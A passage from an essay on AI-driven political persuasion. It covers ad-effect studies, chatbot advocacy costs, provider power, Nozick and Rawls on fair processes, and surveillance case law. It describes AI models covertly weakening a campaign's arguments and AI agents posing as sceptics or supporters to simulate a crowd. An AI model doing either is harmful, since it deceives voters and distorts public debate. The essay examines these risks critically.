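Political advertising also reaches millions of people, and its effects are usually small. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 49 adverts from the 2016 U.S. presidential race and found small average effects on people's opinions of the candidates and on how they planned to vote. The effects were similarly small across parties, in battleground states and elsewhere, and for attack adverts and positive ones.

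This is good evidence against assuming that a message changes minds just because many people see it. But by the time of those adverts, most Americans had heard a great deal about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Chen, Kalla and Le found that a short video changed people's views much more on college fees, where fewer people probably had firm views. AI may likewise have little effect on views of a famous candidate and considerably more on views of a transit board or an unfamiliar law.

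People's limited attention is another obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A weak message that reaches everyone can easily have more influence than a very persuasive one that reaches 1% of people.

Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out. If Maria talks to one chatbot that favours assisted dying and another that opposes it, she may end up where she started, but better informed. This only works if both sides reach the same people and argue about equally well. If opponents of assisted dying reach only voters who already agree with them, they won't offset the other side's influence. On a minor local question, there may be no organised opposition.

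Cheap advocacy could help people who have always had too little of it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Campaign texting already shows signs of this. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, who uses AI to text voters although he is "pretty against AI". A candidate like him may have few volunteers, but AI lets him answer thousands of people.

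AI lowers the cost of arguing with people, but not the cost of getting their attention. In the experiment with Meta adverts, attention cost over 70 times as much as the AI, and a rich campaign can buy far more attention than a poor one. According to Reuters, fees for shaping chatbots' answers range from hundreds of dollars a month for simple monitoring to tens of thousands. A small charity will probably save the most if it already has an audience and lacks only the staff to talk to them.

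### Power for the companies that build the models

Even if every campaign can afford the same AI, the company that supplies it may gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues give the example of a company deciding which positions its models will and won't argue for. Suppose both sides of the assisted dying debate use the same model, and it moves people 13 points when arguing in favour but only 11 when arguing against. If each side reaches the same people, public opinion will move about 2 points toward legalisation, even though neither campaign paid for an advantage.

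Newspaper owners and printers have had similar power. A printer who disliked a leaflet could refuse to print it, but then the campaign knew it needed another printer. He couldn't easily print the leaflet and make every argument in it slightly less convincing. An AI company could weaken the arguments in a campaign's conversations this way, on purpose or by accident, and the campaign might never notice.

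Companies can use the same power well, as GPT-5.2's usual refusal to promote conspiracy theories suggests. But on ordinary political questions, they seem to have allowed a good deal of persuasion. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, models from four companies followed instructions to argue the assigned side in every conversation.

Outsiders can't easily tell when a company is using this power. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) reports that the companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources. Competition and open models offer some protection, since campaigns and voters can switch to another chatbot or run a model on their own computers. But switching helps only if people notice a problem and the alternatives don't share it. Open models also make it harder for a company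 to stop fraudsters from using persuasive AI.

### When the crowd is simulated

One operator can also make AI look like several people who agree. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a small version of this in Japan. They had 480 people talk with a chatbot that encouraged them to eat more healthily. For most participants, a second AI named Yuu joined in as another listener. Yuu raised doubts at first. In some groups it accepted the advice in the third of five turns, and in another it never did. Some participants also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

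The paper's title overstates the result. People who had chatted with Yuu and then saw it persuaded moved 0.63 points further on a 5-point scale than people whose Yuu remained doubtful. The fairer comparison is with people who talked only to the persuader. The reported differences imply that seeing Yuu agree added about 0.27 points for people who had chatted with it first, which wasn't statistically significant. People who saw Yuu agree without chatting with it first moved slightly less than those who talked only to the persuader.

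Seeing Yuu remain doubtful had a clearer effect, reducing the change by 0.36 points compared with having no Yuu, a significant difference. If the result holds for politics, a fake sceptic could be more useful to a campaign than a fake supporter. The campaign could send fake sceptics into its opponents' conversations to make the opponents' arguments less convincing.

People in the experiment could tell from Yuu's label that it was a "dialogue agent", and they might have followed it more readily if they had thought it was a person. They had some reason to give its agreement little weight, because another person's agreement is useful partly as a second opinion. If ten colleagues independently read the assisted dying bill and all think it is safe, Maria has better evidence than if one AI says so from ten accounts, because those accounts all repeat the same opinion.

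People have faked crowds for a long time. Theatres hired audience members to applaud, and companies pay for false reviews. These practices aren't legitimate either, so they don't excuse a simulated crowd. But people who pose as supporters cost money, and a campaign can run ten thousand AI accounts without trusting ten thousand people.

### Can fair steps lead to an unfair result?

A simulated crowd is dishonest, but it is harder to say what would be wrong with a million honest conversations. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about wealth.

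Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. In his best-known example, a million people each freely pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick thought nobody could complain, because the fans chose to pay and everyone else still had what they had before. To preserve the original distribution, a government would have to keep stopping people from doing what they wanted with their share.

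Applied to persuasion, Nozick's principle implies that if a million people change their minds through acceptable conversations, the resulting public opinion is legitimate, however large the shift and even if one company's model caused it. Someone who wanted to restore the earlier balance of opinion would have to interfere with conversations that people had freely chosen. This is a serious objection to judging a shift's legitimacy by its size.

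However, Nozick was writing about property. Chamberlain's fans spend only their own money, whereas a million voters who change their minds about assisted dying may change the law for everyone, including patients who have never used a chatbot. A million voters persuaded by volunteers could do the same, so this doesn't count against AI in particular.

John Rawls argued against Nozick, in an essay he later included in *Political Liberalism* (1993), that many separate agreements, each apparently fair, can together erode the conditions that make agreements fair, even if nobody cheats. People who sign a contract can't foresee how it will combine with everybody else's, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. Rawls therefore wanted institutions such as tax and inheritance law to maintain fair conditions, while leaving people free to make their own agreements within them.

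The same thing could happen to persuasion. When Maria is the first nurse on her ward to use the chatbot, she can check what it tells her with colleagues who learned about assisted dying elsewhere. Once all of them have used it, they may only repeat its claims to her. The local groups that used to argue for each side may also have closed because nobody needed volunteers any more. Even if the chatbot had the same conversation with the last nurse as it had with Maria, the last nurse would find it harder to discover a mistake.

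A follower of Nozick could reply that if people can no longer check what they hear, the later conversations aren't just, so his principle doesn't imply that the result is just. This reply seems right, and it narrows the dispute to when someone should act. On Nozick's view, there is nothing to correct until somebody has wronged somebody, whereas Rawls's view would let a government act earlier, for example by funding independent local news or preventing one company from supplying all the chatbots, even if every conversation so far had been fine.

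For persuasion, acting earlier seems more sensible, because the people who would have to notice the problem may all get their information from the same source. But Rawls's argument shows only that fair conversations could erode fair conditions, not that AI is doing so. Chatbots might also improve those conditions by giving people like Maria arguments they would otherwise never hear. Research is needed to determine which of these happens.

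### Following a car and tracking everyone

U.S. courts have faced a similar problem with surveillance. Police officers don't need a warrant to follow a car on public roads. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court also let them use a radio beeper to do so. With satellite tracking, police could later follow a car constantly for weeks at almost no cost.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Constitution. The majority's reason was that police had physically attached the device to the car, but five justices expressed concern about long-term tracking itself. Justice Samuel Alito observed that the cost of following someone for weeks had once protected people's privacy, because police rarely thought it worth the expense.

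*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) went further. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records from his phone companies, without touching his property. The Court held, five to four, that they generally needed a warrant for such records. An officer might lawfully have seen him at any one of the recorded places, but the complete record revealed much more about his life than any single sighting.

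The cases suggest that a society may tolerate a practice partly because it is expensive, even if its rules never mention the expense. Few people have worried about a campaign having an honest private conversation with every voter, perhaps because no campaign could have afforded it. If the cost of these conversations falls far enough, the fact that canvassers were always allowed to have them doesn't settle whether the rules are still adequate.

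But the comparison has limits. The Court was restricting the government's power to search, whereas political persuasion by private groups usually has strong legal protection as speech. People may also choose to talk to a chatbot and learn from it, whereas they gain nothing from being secretly tracked.

The most important difference is who can complain. Carpenter could object because the government had collected months of records about him. If a chatbot has one conversation with each of a million people, no individual has experienced anything unusual, and any harm is to the public as a whole. The surveillance cases are a closer match for a chatbot that talks to Maria every day for years and remembers all of it than for one that has a million short conversations with strangers and remembers none of them.

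### What a population-level comparison would have to measure

To find out whether human persuasion would have produced the same change in public opinion, researchers would first have to decide how large the human campaign should be. With the AI's budget of £250,000, it could afford about 7,700 conversations with canvassers and would probably have little effect on the country. A million conversations might produce about half the AI's immediate shift, but they would cost £33 million. A defender of AI might prefer this second comparison, but the first, which a critic might choose, is closer to what would probably have happened without AI.

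The researchers would then need to know what AI had replaced. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should find out for whom, and how often, AI replaces other persuasion, and when it reaches people who would otherwise have met none. A chatbot that makes some mistakes may still leave a voter better informed if it replaces a misleading advert, but it may do harm if it takes the place of a long talk with a well-informed friend.

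A trial of campaign texting would have to include everyone who received a text, not only those who replied. If 1.2% of recipients have a conversation that moves them 13 points, the average recipient moves only about 0.15 points. Detecting this with a single survey would take over 600,000 people per group, assuming that opinions have a standard deviation of about 30 points. If only 1.9 points of the shift lasted, detecting what remained would take tens of millions per group. A smaller trial that found no effect would therefore be little evidence about whether the texts had worked.

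General-purpose chatbots reach more people, but researchers can't easily stop half a country from using them. They could instead watch what happens when a company updates its model. If the new version answers questions about assisted dying differently, and its users' opinions then change while other people's don't, the update probably contributed. Researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly and record the chatbots' answers. They would also have to follow people who don't use chatbots, because users may repeat what they have heard to them.

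An average shift wouldn't be enough, either. Two populations could both move 3 points toward legalisation, one because people had found many different reasons and the other because everyone had heard the same three claims from one model. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people for their reasons, check whether those reasons were true, and compare them with the answers people got from their chatbots. They could then see whether people who rely on the same model make the same mistakes, and whether a correction reaches them.
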